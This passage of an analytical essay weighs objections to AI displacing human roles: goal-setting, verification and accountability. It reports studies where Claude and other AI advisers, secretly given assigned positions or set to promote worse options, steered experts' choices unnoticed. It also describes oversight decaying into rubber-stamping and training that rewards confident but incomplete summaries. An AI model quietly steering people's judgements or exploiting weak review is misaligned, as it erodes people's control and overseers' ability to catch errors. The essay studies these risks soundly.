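which gives a *w* of about 0.68. Anthropic's researchers presumably don't go wrong two times out of three. They could still gain by leaving only their weak moments to Claude, but Anthropic could identify those moments because it knew how the sessions had ended. A researcher in the middle of a session has the same difficulty as a chess player who doesn't know which of the engine's moves to overrule.

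Anthropic's project on supervising a strong model with a weak one fits the objection better. The Claude agents far outperformed two researchers, but people had chosen the problem, and Anthropic considers setting that direction the only meaningful role a person played. The result carried over poorly to full-scale models, so the agents may have satisfied the scoring rules better than they served the company's purpose, and someone who knew that purpose had to notice the difference.

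In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they tested only the last two. The expert or model described each experiment, and the same AI coding agent carried it out, so programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one processor. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and their best attempt became the standard for that task.

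The score, called a multiplier, is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

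People had chosen all eight problems, so these results don't show that AI can find problems worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either. The best experts did have one clear advantage, which was that they measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this.

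*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, comes closer to testing the choice of problems. It tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. The researchers' opinions define the right answers, so a model with better judgement would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. But most models did little better than guessing, which is hard to explain by better judgement.

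Limited evidence suggests that people are better than AI at choosing which problems to work on. Their lead has shrunk much more in deciding how to investigate a chosen problem.

### Turning a wish into a specification

According to Anthropic, engineers can now give Claude an underspecified problem and let it find the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, which would normally have taken two or three days. The request was vague about the cause, but nobody had to work out the goal, because everyone wanted the crashes to stop.

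In harder versions of four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to decide for themselves what a good result was. The models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden scores poorly.

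Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is biased against the model because the experts had known the scoring method. But a similar drop for Opus 4.5 suggests that AI does better research when someone else has defined success.

People who know a subject well are better able to define the goal. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that expertise in the task's subject helped people use the tool effectively, while programming skill did not. Subject experts also recovered more easily from misunderstandings. For now, this gives firms a selfish reason to keep such experts, but that reason could weaken as models get better at asking people what they mean.

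### When the adviser knows more than the boss

Someone can have the final say over goals and still have little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Formal authority may come from ownership or a contract. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often have little influence over what the directors do.

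In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate are looking for a project. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the best project for her, worth *B*. If only he is informed, he suggests his own favourite, which is worth a share *α* of *B* to her on average. She accepts it, because she could easily pick something worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before she pays for her research, the boss can therefore expect

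$$EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$$

Being informed is worth *B*(1 − *eα*) to her. Suppose *B* is $1 million. If the subordinate has a 50 percent chance of finding out what the projects are worth, and his favourites give her 60 percent of what she could get, being informed is worth $700,000. If he has a 95 percent chance and his favourites give her 90 percent, it is worth only $145,000. If the research would take $200,000 worth of her time, she should do it in the first case and approve his suggestions unread in the second.

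The boss has the same right to decide in both cases. She gives up real authority because the subordinate has become more capable and wants nearly the same things she does. She would do the same with an AI system that became more capable and better aligned, although Aghion and Tirole wrote about human organisations. A boss who never looks into the projects also has trouble finding out whether *α* is still 0.9.

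Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates, and AI is likely to increase both. In its reply to the objection, Anthropic points out that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of research work, so people who do only that can steer far more projects. If it is 5 percent, one researcher could direct 20 times as many. They would spend as much time as before directing each project, but would no longer learn about the project by doing the other 95 percent of the work.

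The boss in the model still has control in the sense that matters for the argument, because she can do the research and overrule her subordinate whenever she thinks it is worth the effort. She loses control only if no amount of research would let her understand the choice in time, or if she doesn't realise there is a choice.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand their work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 people experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either expanding the programme or ending it.

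*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that the recommendation required: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, whether to assess all members or only the enrolled farms, whether to weight the results by farm or by production, and which of two statistical methods of comparison to use. Competent analysts could defend either option in each case.

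For each participant, a coin flip determined which option Claude would favour in each choice, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), Claude had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify any data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

Some of these technical-sounding choices decide whose interests count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cooperative has 90 small farms, which grow 20 percent of its crops, and ten large ones, which grow the rest. The programme makes the small farms 6 percent more productive and the large ones 1 percent. The average gain is 5.5 percent if each farm counts equally and 2 percent if farms are weighted by production. The fictional board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent, so it would expand the programme if it used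 the first average and end it if it used the second.

Participants chose the option Claude favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if Claude had no influence. When Claude disagreed with a side they had already taken, they switched in 60 percent of cases. Claude's preference about the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This prediction comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the 86 percent.

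More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than Claude's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated Claude's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned Claude. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people's decisions, but nobody suspected the coin flips.

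This may have been a sensible way to work. Both options were defensible, the participants knew little about farming, and Claude made them faster and more careful. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent done with it, and the typical time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. Like the boss with the good subordinate, the participants benefited from relying on Claude, but Claude settled most of the questions that had no correct answer.

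They might have resisted more if they had cared about the outcome. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the task had low stakes and involved few values, and suspects people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. A board member with a small farm would probably object to weighting by production if someone mentioned the choice. Claude also had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary assistant would not have.

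Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, with decisions closer to people's own lives. The 233 participants considered situations such as buying a fitness tracker or having a fight with a close friend. Some of their AI advisers were secretly set up to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones, and at least three quarters of participants still called them helpful. The researchers had made up the situations, so participants again had little to lose, but here the advisers led them towards options that the researchers had designed to be worse.

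People influence each other in similar ways. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices in property listings. The changed prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, though the agents mostly denied it while the students admitted it. Ministers have always depended on civil servants who know more than they do, yet few people conclude from this that elected governments control nothing.

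But a minister can ask several advisers, who will often disagree. According to KIberblick, Claude chose the same five options in 91 percent of test runs when it had no assigned preference. If thousands of organisations asked Claude for advice, they might all weight their results by production, and each would have an expert who believed the decision was their own.

### What the objection protects

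The objection is right that people's interests remain the standard for judging what AI does. However skilled AI becomes, a result that people would reject is not a success, so people always have a standard for correcting it. But to apply that standard they need to know what they want, and Anthropic warns that AI can weaken some users' ability to make their own value judgements.

Even if people must set the goals, most people could be left without a role. A cooperative with hundreds of members needs only one board to set its goals, and the board could meet once a year while AI did everything else. The members would still have a stake in the result, but they would lose the leverage that comes from doing the work. AI might predict what members want well enough that the board stopped asking them. That could go well for years, but the members would need some other way to object when a prediction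 was wrong.

Some protections for the few people who do set goals take only minutes, so competition gives firms little reason to drop them. According to KIberblick, the study suggests that agents could make the best case for every option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. Experts can also write down which way they lean before they ask the agent.

But they work only for choices that someone has recognised as important, and a large project may involve thousands of choices. Under Schneier's proposal, machines would send the hard cases back to people, but the machines would still decide which cases are hard. An agent might make the four analytical choices itself, as routine, and ask the cooperative's board only whether to expand the programme or end it. The board would then make the final decision using a report that had already given the small farms almost no weight.

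## The objection that people must verify the work

The board of the farming cooperative could have had someone check Claude's report before acting on it, and a second objection to the first premise is that people will be needed for such checks. As AI makes reports, code and designs almost free, firms will have far more of them, and a wrong one will do as much damage as before. Checking then becomes the scarce and valuable task, so people move from doing the work to verifying it instead of leaving production. If this is right, people keep both their pay and their oversight of AI through the same job.

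### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the most detailed economic version of this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that people's capacity to verify AI's work will limit growth, rather than a shortage of intelligence. Restrepo concluded that nobody would miss human workers, but Catalini, Hui and Wu answer that people "will indeed be missed", partly as verifiers.

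In their model, each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power grows, and a cost to verify:

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

Here *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was good, and *S* is the experience that lets an expert judge the work sooner. A firm uses AI for a task when the AI costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result only if the cost of checking, *c*<sub>H</sub>, is below *B*, the most it will spend. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

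| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work without a proper check |
| **Expensive to automate** | Artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Tacit zone: people do work that is hard to judge |

Suppose an expert costs $60 an hour, *S* is 3, and the firm will spend up to $1,000 on a check. A program whose faults show up within an hour costs $20 to verify. A hiring plan whose faults take 1,000 working hours to show up costs $20,000, so the firm either does without AI or uses it unchecked. Nobody would watch a hiring plan full time for six months, but Catalini and colleagues treat the cost as the price of staying responsible for the outcome until it is known. This may exaggerate the cost of slow tasks, because one person can be responsible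 for many plans at once.

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top row, but not from right to left. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the runaway risk zone to grow, and think competition will lead firms to use AI there anyway. They measure the resulting harm as (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of work AI does, *s* is the share that people verify, and *τ* is how well the AI's aims match what people want. If a firm's staff can verify 1,000 tasks a month, they cover half the work when AI does 2,000 tasks and 1 percent when it does 100,000. If one unverified task in 100 goes against the firm's wishes, the number of such tasks rises from 10 to 990 a month.

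The experience that makes verification affordable may also run out. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI takes over the routine jobs where beginners learn. In the model, experience settles at

$$S = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d}$$

where *T*<sub>m</sub> is the share of time people spend on routine work, *T*<sub>sim</sub> is the share they spend practising on simulated cases, and *d* is the share of experience that fades each year. If people spend half their time on routine work, never practise, and lose a tenth of their experience a year, *S* is 5. If AI then takes over four fifths of the routine work, *S* falls to 1 and every check costs five times as much. To prevent this, people would have to spend 40 percent of their time on practice that produces nothing to sell. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds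 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their account, although it measures jobs and not skill.

The scarcity of good verifiers does not guarantee them work either. Suppose wages rise faster than experience, so that an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much. This expert needs a quarter of the time for each check, but the check costs twice as much. Some firms will pay, and others will hire someone cheaper or skip the check. In this model, a task can be valuable to society but too expensive for the firm that ought to pay for it, whereas the simple form of the objection assumes that people will be hired to do any valuable task.

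### What scientists report

The model is theoretical, but scientists have begun to report something like the bottleneck it describes. In a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science*, scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 percent of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and that 41 percent had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses. The respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, describes the problem as a gap between what scientists can predict and what they can validate.

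Much of this later work consists of physical experiments and data collection. A biologist who grows cells to test an AI's hypothesis is verifying it, but may be needed more for manual work than for judgement. The Stanford researcher James Zou, who has built fully virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that physical ones can so far handle some chemistry experiments but little else, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The backlog therefore shows that people are still needed in laboratories, but better robots could change that even without new methods of verification.

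Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. These figures support the claim that AI creates checking work, but checking is still a small part of most of these scientists' jobs, and most of the saved time goes back into research.

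They don't seem to check everything, either. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT, so the share they checked could be higher.

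### When a machine can check the answer

How much of the work people have to check depends on the field. Codreanu told Hall that a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to build a predicted protein in a laboratory and test what it does in a living system.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which hundreds of other results depended. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which starts with a list of conditions that each involve up to three on-off switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With *n* switches there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. The hypothesis stated that any method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's method needs about

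$$2^{\,n \cdot \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}}$$

steps, leaving out constant factors. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI published the result with a proof in Lean. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can check each step. Such a proof can be valid even if no person has followed the argument. Mathematicians reading a proof can take a long time to find a mistake. László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The first premise is therefore true for the steps of a formal proof, because a person rechecking them all would only add delay.

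Lean can't confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. If someone defined "running time" so that it left out some of the steps, Lean would accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes this as a bigger worry than bugs in Lean, and cites a paper arguing that a Lean formalization did not match the written proof.

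In OpenAI's case, the Lean proof covers a slightly slower method than the paper does, with (log log *n*)<sup>2</sup> in place of log log *n*. That fraction also shrinks towards zero, so the slower method still refutes the hypothesis. A day after the announcement, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published a note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He had read the formal statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result. He also calculated, as the paper had not, that its method does better than trying every setting only for problems with at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which no computer could store. People were therefore still useful for judging what the theorem meant and what it was good for, although both are much smaller jobs than checking the proof.

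AI has begun to do part of those jobs as well. Anthropic published its own refutation, and its paper, as quoted by Novaknown, says that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The company kept the formal statement short so that a person could read it. Both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical kind of computer, while their papers described an ordinary one. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, later reported machine-checked proofs, written by Claude agents, that connected the two. His records list one point that "remains a reading, not a theorem": whether the formal definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook's.

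### When nobody can tell yet

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. A company that asks AI for a plan to enter a new market may not know for five years whether the plan was good. Until then, a human reviewer can only give a second opinion, perhaps with no better evidence than the AI had. In the experiments up to 2023, such opinions tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate than the person. If people disagree about what counts as success, as they might about a new history curriculum, even waiting for the results won't settle whether the work was good.

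Catalini and colleagues describe work with slow feedback as easy to fake. An AI system can produce good quarterly figures or a persuasive argument years before the failure appears. Their historical examples are thalidomide, a drug that chemists made before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and the complex debt products that banks sold before the 2008 crash. People made both mistakes without AI, so slow feedback is a problem for human verifiers too and gives a firm no particular reason to prefer them.

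A firm could use AI to check AI, which is fast and cheap. Catalini and colleagues call this a source of false confidence, because a checker trained on the same data as the AI doing the work may have the same blind spots. In an invented example, an AI makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 tasks. An AI checker misses 800 of them because it shares the misunderstanding that caused them, and catches 95 percent of the rest. A person catches half of all errors, whatever their cause.

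| Checks | Errors left if 800 are shared | Errors left if 20 are shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| One AI checker | 860 | 119 |
| Two AI checkers of the same kind | 803 | 25 |
| One AI checker and one person | 430 | 60 |

In the middle column, the person is far more useful than a second AI checker, despite catching only half of the errors. A third or tenth copy of the checker would hardly help, because it would miss the same 800 errors. In the right-hand column, the second AI checker is better than the person. So whether people should check AI's work depends heavily on how many errors the AI worker and AI checker share. Catalini and colleagues assume the number is large, but they have not measured it, and it probably varies between tasks.

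Even in the middle column, the person helps by making different mistakes from the AI, and another company's AI model might do that too. If it caught half of the 800 shared errors, it would be at least as good as the person and probably cheaper. In mathematics, the proof-checking program Lean is an even more independent check. Copies of one model wrote and reviewed Anthropic's proof, but Lean checks each step by fixed rules, so it doesn't share the model's mistakes in judgment.

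### Whether people can keep checking

Even where people are the best verifiers, they have to remain able to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. At the invoice company, the clerk knew the suppliers and their habits from preparing every payment. After two years of only approving the agent's work, the clerk has to recognise the one payment the agent got wrong, which is likely to be a hard case. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because the clerk gets even less practice.

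In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite a study that links AI use in colonoscopies to a loss of skill among doctors. They also cite research on software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate.

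Some of this evidence is only loosely related to oversight. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is weak evidence about people who approve an agent's actions. Shortcuts can also be sensible, since a developer who reads every line may never finish. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because doctors need the skill it measured to notice what the AI has missed. Together, the studies make it plausible that overseers get worse, but they don't show how quickly this happens to someone who oversees agents for a living.

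Even a skilled and motivated person needs time. Suppose that a clerk has to approve 400 actions in a seven-hour shift. Without any breaks, that leaves

$$\frac{7 \times 3{,}600}{400} = 63 \text{ seconds}$$

for each one. If a proper check takes three minutes, the clerk can do 140 of them and has no time at all for the other 260. Or the clerk can check 100 properly and give the other 300 an average of 24 seconds each. The company's records will show 400 human approvals either way. Pistillo and colleagues write that the volume of AI's output forces reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping it and handing the review to more AI agents.

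This kind of nominal oversight can also affect the AI. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether people approve of the output. A tired clerk tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals can favour confident summaries over complete ones. Confident but incomplete summaries then make it harder for the next clerk to notice a problem. This loop could arise without any developer intending it, though Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not as something researchers have observed from start to finish.

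### Designing a better check

Defenders of the objection can reply that 400 approvals a day is just a badly designed job. Mitchell and colleagues, who want to keep people in the process, propose many improvements. A firm can set limits within which the agent needs no approval, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related actions so that a person can judge them together. It can also make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the agent's work, and have them do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills.

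Suppose that 300 of the clerk's 400 daily actions fall within such limits, and the clerk reviews a random 15 of them. The other 100 form 25 groups of related actions, each reviewed together. That makes 40 reviews a day, with ten and a half minutes for each. This adds nothing to the company's wage bill, so it has little competitive reason to refuse. But nobody looks at the remaining 285 actions, so the limits have to be right. A forged letter that looks like a routine change of address could pass unseen.

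The company also needs to know whether the clerk is catching anything. It can't tell from the approvals, because nobody knows about the errors the clerk missed. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, who hardly ever see a real bomb. They use threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener notices.

Planted errors could measure the clerk's work in the same way. If the company plants four a day for 20 days and the clerk catches 60 of the 80, the clerk's true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 65 and 85 percent. If the clerk catches only eight, the check does little, however many approvals are on file. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The planted errors may also keep the clerk more alert, since there is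 something to find every day.

A company that tests reviewers by planting errors can plant only the kinds it has thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge employees' performance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. A manager who suspects that a check exists in name only may prefer not to test it, because an accurate result could oblige the company to slow down.

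### Who gets the work

The objection is right that cheap output makes verification more important, but it equates verification with human work. The best ways to improve verification often need fewer people. Lean does nearly all the checking of a formal proof, and the redesigned invoice process replaces 400 human approvals with 40 reviews. A company could also give its planted errors to an AI checker. If the AI caught 78 of the 80 and the clerk caught 60, the company would have a reason to end the human oversight that the test was supposed to improve.

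People may also verify important work without earning a living from it. OpenAI recruited three academics, including the two who had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to examine its refutation of the hypothesis. According to Novaknown, they took no payment. Academics may do this for a famous result, but nobody is likely to check a supplier's invoices without being paid.

AI did create more work for reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but the number of code changes grew faster than the number of reviewers. Human oversight can therefore shrink even as the number of human verifiers grows.

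Those reviewers may not be needed for long, because their corrections provide data that helps train AI to notice what a good reviewer would. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". They expect firms to keep paying for expert verification mainly where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

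## The objection that someone must be accountable

The last major objection is to the second premise, that competing organisations remove people from steps where AI does at least as well alone. When a decision harms somebody, courts, regulators, insurers and customers want a person who can answer for it. According to the objection, organisations such as hospitals and banks will therefore keep people in many processes even where they add nothing to the result. A doctor's signature may not improve an AI's prescription, but a firm that drops a signature the law requires can lose its licence.

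John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, made a similar point in January 2026, when Utah began to let an AI renew prescriptions. He told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in education and employment, so that people can effectively oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

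In most cases the article doesn't require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, it requires a switch rather than a gate. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, where two people with the right competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The word "separately" matters. Suppose that a camera system produces 100 false matches, and that each of the two people wrongly confirms 20 percent of the false matches they judge. If they judge independently, four of the 100 get past both. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time, 12 get past.

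An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. The rule also doesn't apply to police, border, migration and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the Act's strictest human check may be missing where people need it most.

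None of this is binding yet. The duties for the uses listed in the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). These products include toys and watercraft, according to the law firm Garrigues. The EU said it postponed the duties because companies needed technical standards and guidance first (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). So there is no evidence yet on whether Article 14 keeps people in their jobs, or whether those people catch any problems.

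Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

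Under these exceptions, a human gets involved only when someone complains. If a bank refuses 10,000 loans a year and 2 percent of those applicants ask for a human review, the bank needs staff for 200 reviews. The reviews may be a valuable protection for those who ask, but they create very little work.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, so that the processing is no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities reject this in their guidance, where they argue that the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. European law therefore does not accept nominal oversight, but an authority has to look inside the company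 to discover that the employee never changes anything.

### A check that ends by design

In Utah, by contrast, the permission to use an AI system also sets out when human approval ends. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can temporarily adjust how a rule applies to one product if the industry's regulator agrees.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot under this scheme. Its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults, based on facial photographs and medical information. It can prescribe only preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the physician's role shrinks. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and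 a physician reviews them daily. After that, the physician checks a sample once a week.

The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends five minutes on each prescription, one review costs $12.50, or about two and a half months of a patient's fees. At that price, the company has a strong reason to want most of the reviews to end.

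Whether physician reviews should end depends partly on what the early ones can reveal. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, so a physician might object to about four of the first 100. If the AI often made unreasonable recommendations, the physician would soon notice. But a serious mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10 percent chance of occurring among the first 100 patients, and a 39 percent chance among the first 500.

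This seems acceptable for acne creams. Most mistakes would cause mild harm that the patient would see, and a physician who caught the mistake a day or a week later could still stop the treatment. The same timetable would be reckless for a heart drug that can kill within days at the wrong dose. It would also be hard to defend if the company replaced its AI model after the 500th patient, because the earlier reviews would be weak evidence about the new one.

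An older pilot in Utah shows that such a timetable can restrain a company. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled prescription renewals for 192 drugs. Physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then check a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In five months of results, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the physicians worked for Doctronic. Physicians were still approving every renewal when those results came out.

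In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They strongly recommended suspending it (Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The state kept the pilot going but later reported several changes, including independent validation of the company's data and the removal of one drug (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

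State officials also reported that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good reason to doubt that a physician's approval improves the average renewal, but it is weaker evidence about rare dangers, where the critics have the better argument. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous" (Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026)). Episodic review may be enough for routine renewals if someone can restore full review when the samples show problems.

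### Who pays when something goes wrong

Nolla remains responsible after the physician stops approving prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's output. IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI. A patient can therefore have someone to sue even if no doctor saw the prescription.

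The objection has a serious problem, because accountability requires someone who pays or takes the punishment, and a company can do that without employing a reviewer. The company can usually pay more than a reviewer could. If the clerk at the invoice company approves the forged letter and $2 million disappears, nobody will recover much of it from the clerk.

Insurers might still insist on a human check, but only if it reduces claims. When the company uses the later version of the invoice agent, it makes 11 wrong payments a month with the clerk and five without. An insurer that covered only these everyday errors would have to charge more if the company kept the clerk.

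Fraud insurance would be different because an insurer could measure whether clerks prevent fraud. One company might wait many years for a forged letter, but an insurer with 10,000 similar customers would see about 100 attempts a month. It could compare customers that have clerks with customers that don't, and give the first group a discount if the clerks do stop half of the attempts. The discount would let firms see a check's value as a safeguard when they would otherwise see only its cost. But the clerk would then keep the job because the check works, not because someone has to be accountable.

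Insurance works less well when many customers can fail at once. If all 10,000 companies used the same agent and it accepted the same forged letter at each one, the losses would come to $20 billion. Insurers have noticed this risk. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several of them had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Without insurance, a firm again has little reason to prevent a disaster larger than it could pay for. And if a policy covers human mistakes but not the AI's, a firm may add a human signature just to stay covered.

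Money can't replace every kind of accountability. A company can't go to prison, and a defendant may want to hear the reasons for a sentence from a judge who could have decided otherwise. In these cases the objection doesn't depend on whether an AI would make fewer mistakes. There are far fewer jobs of this kind than jobs handling invoices and prescriptions, but they include judges, ministers and military commanders, whose decisions matter much more for people's control over society.

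### Blame without power

A person who is legally accountable for a decision may have had little influence over it. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

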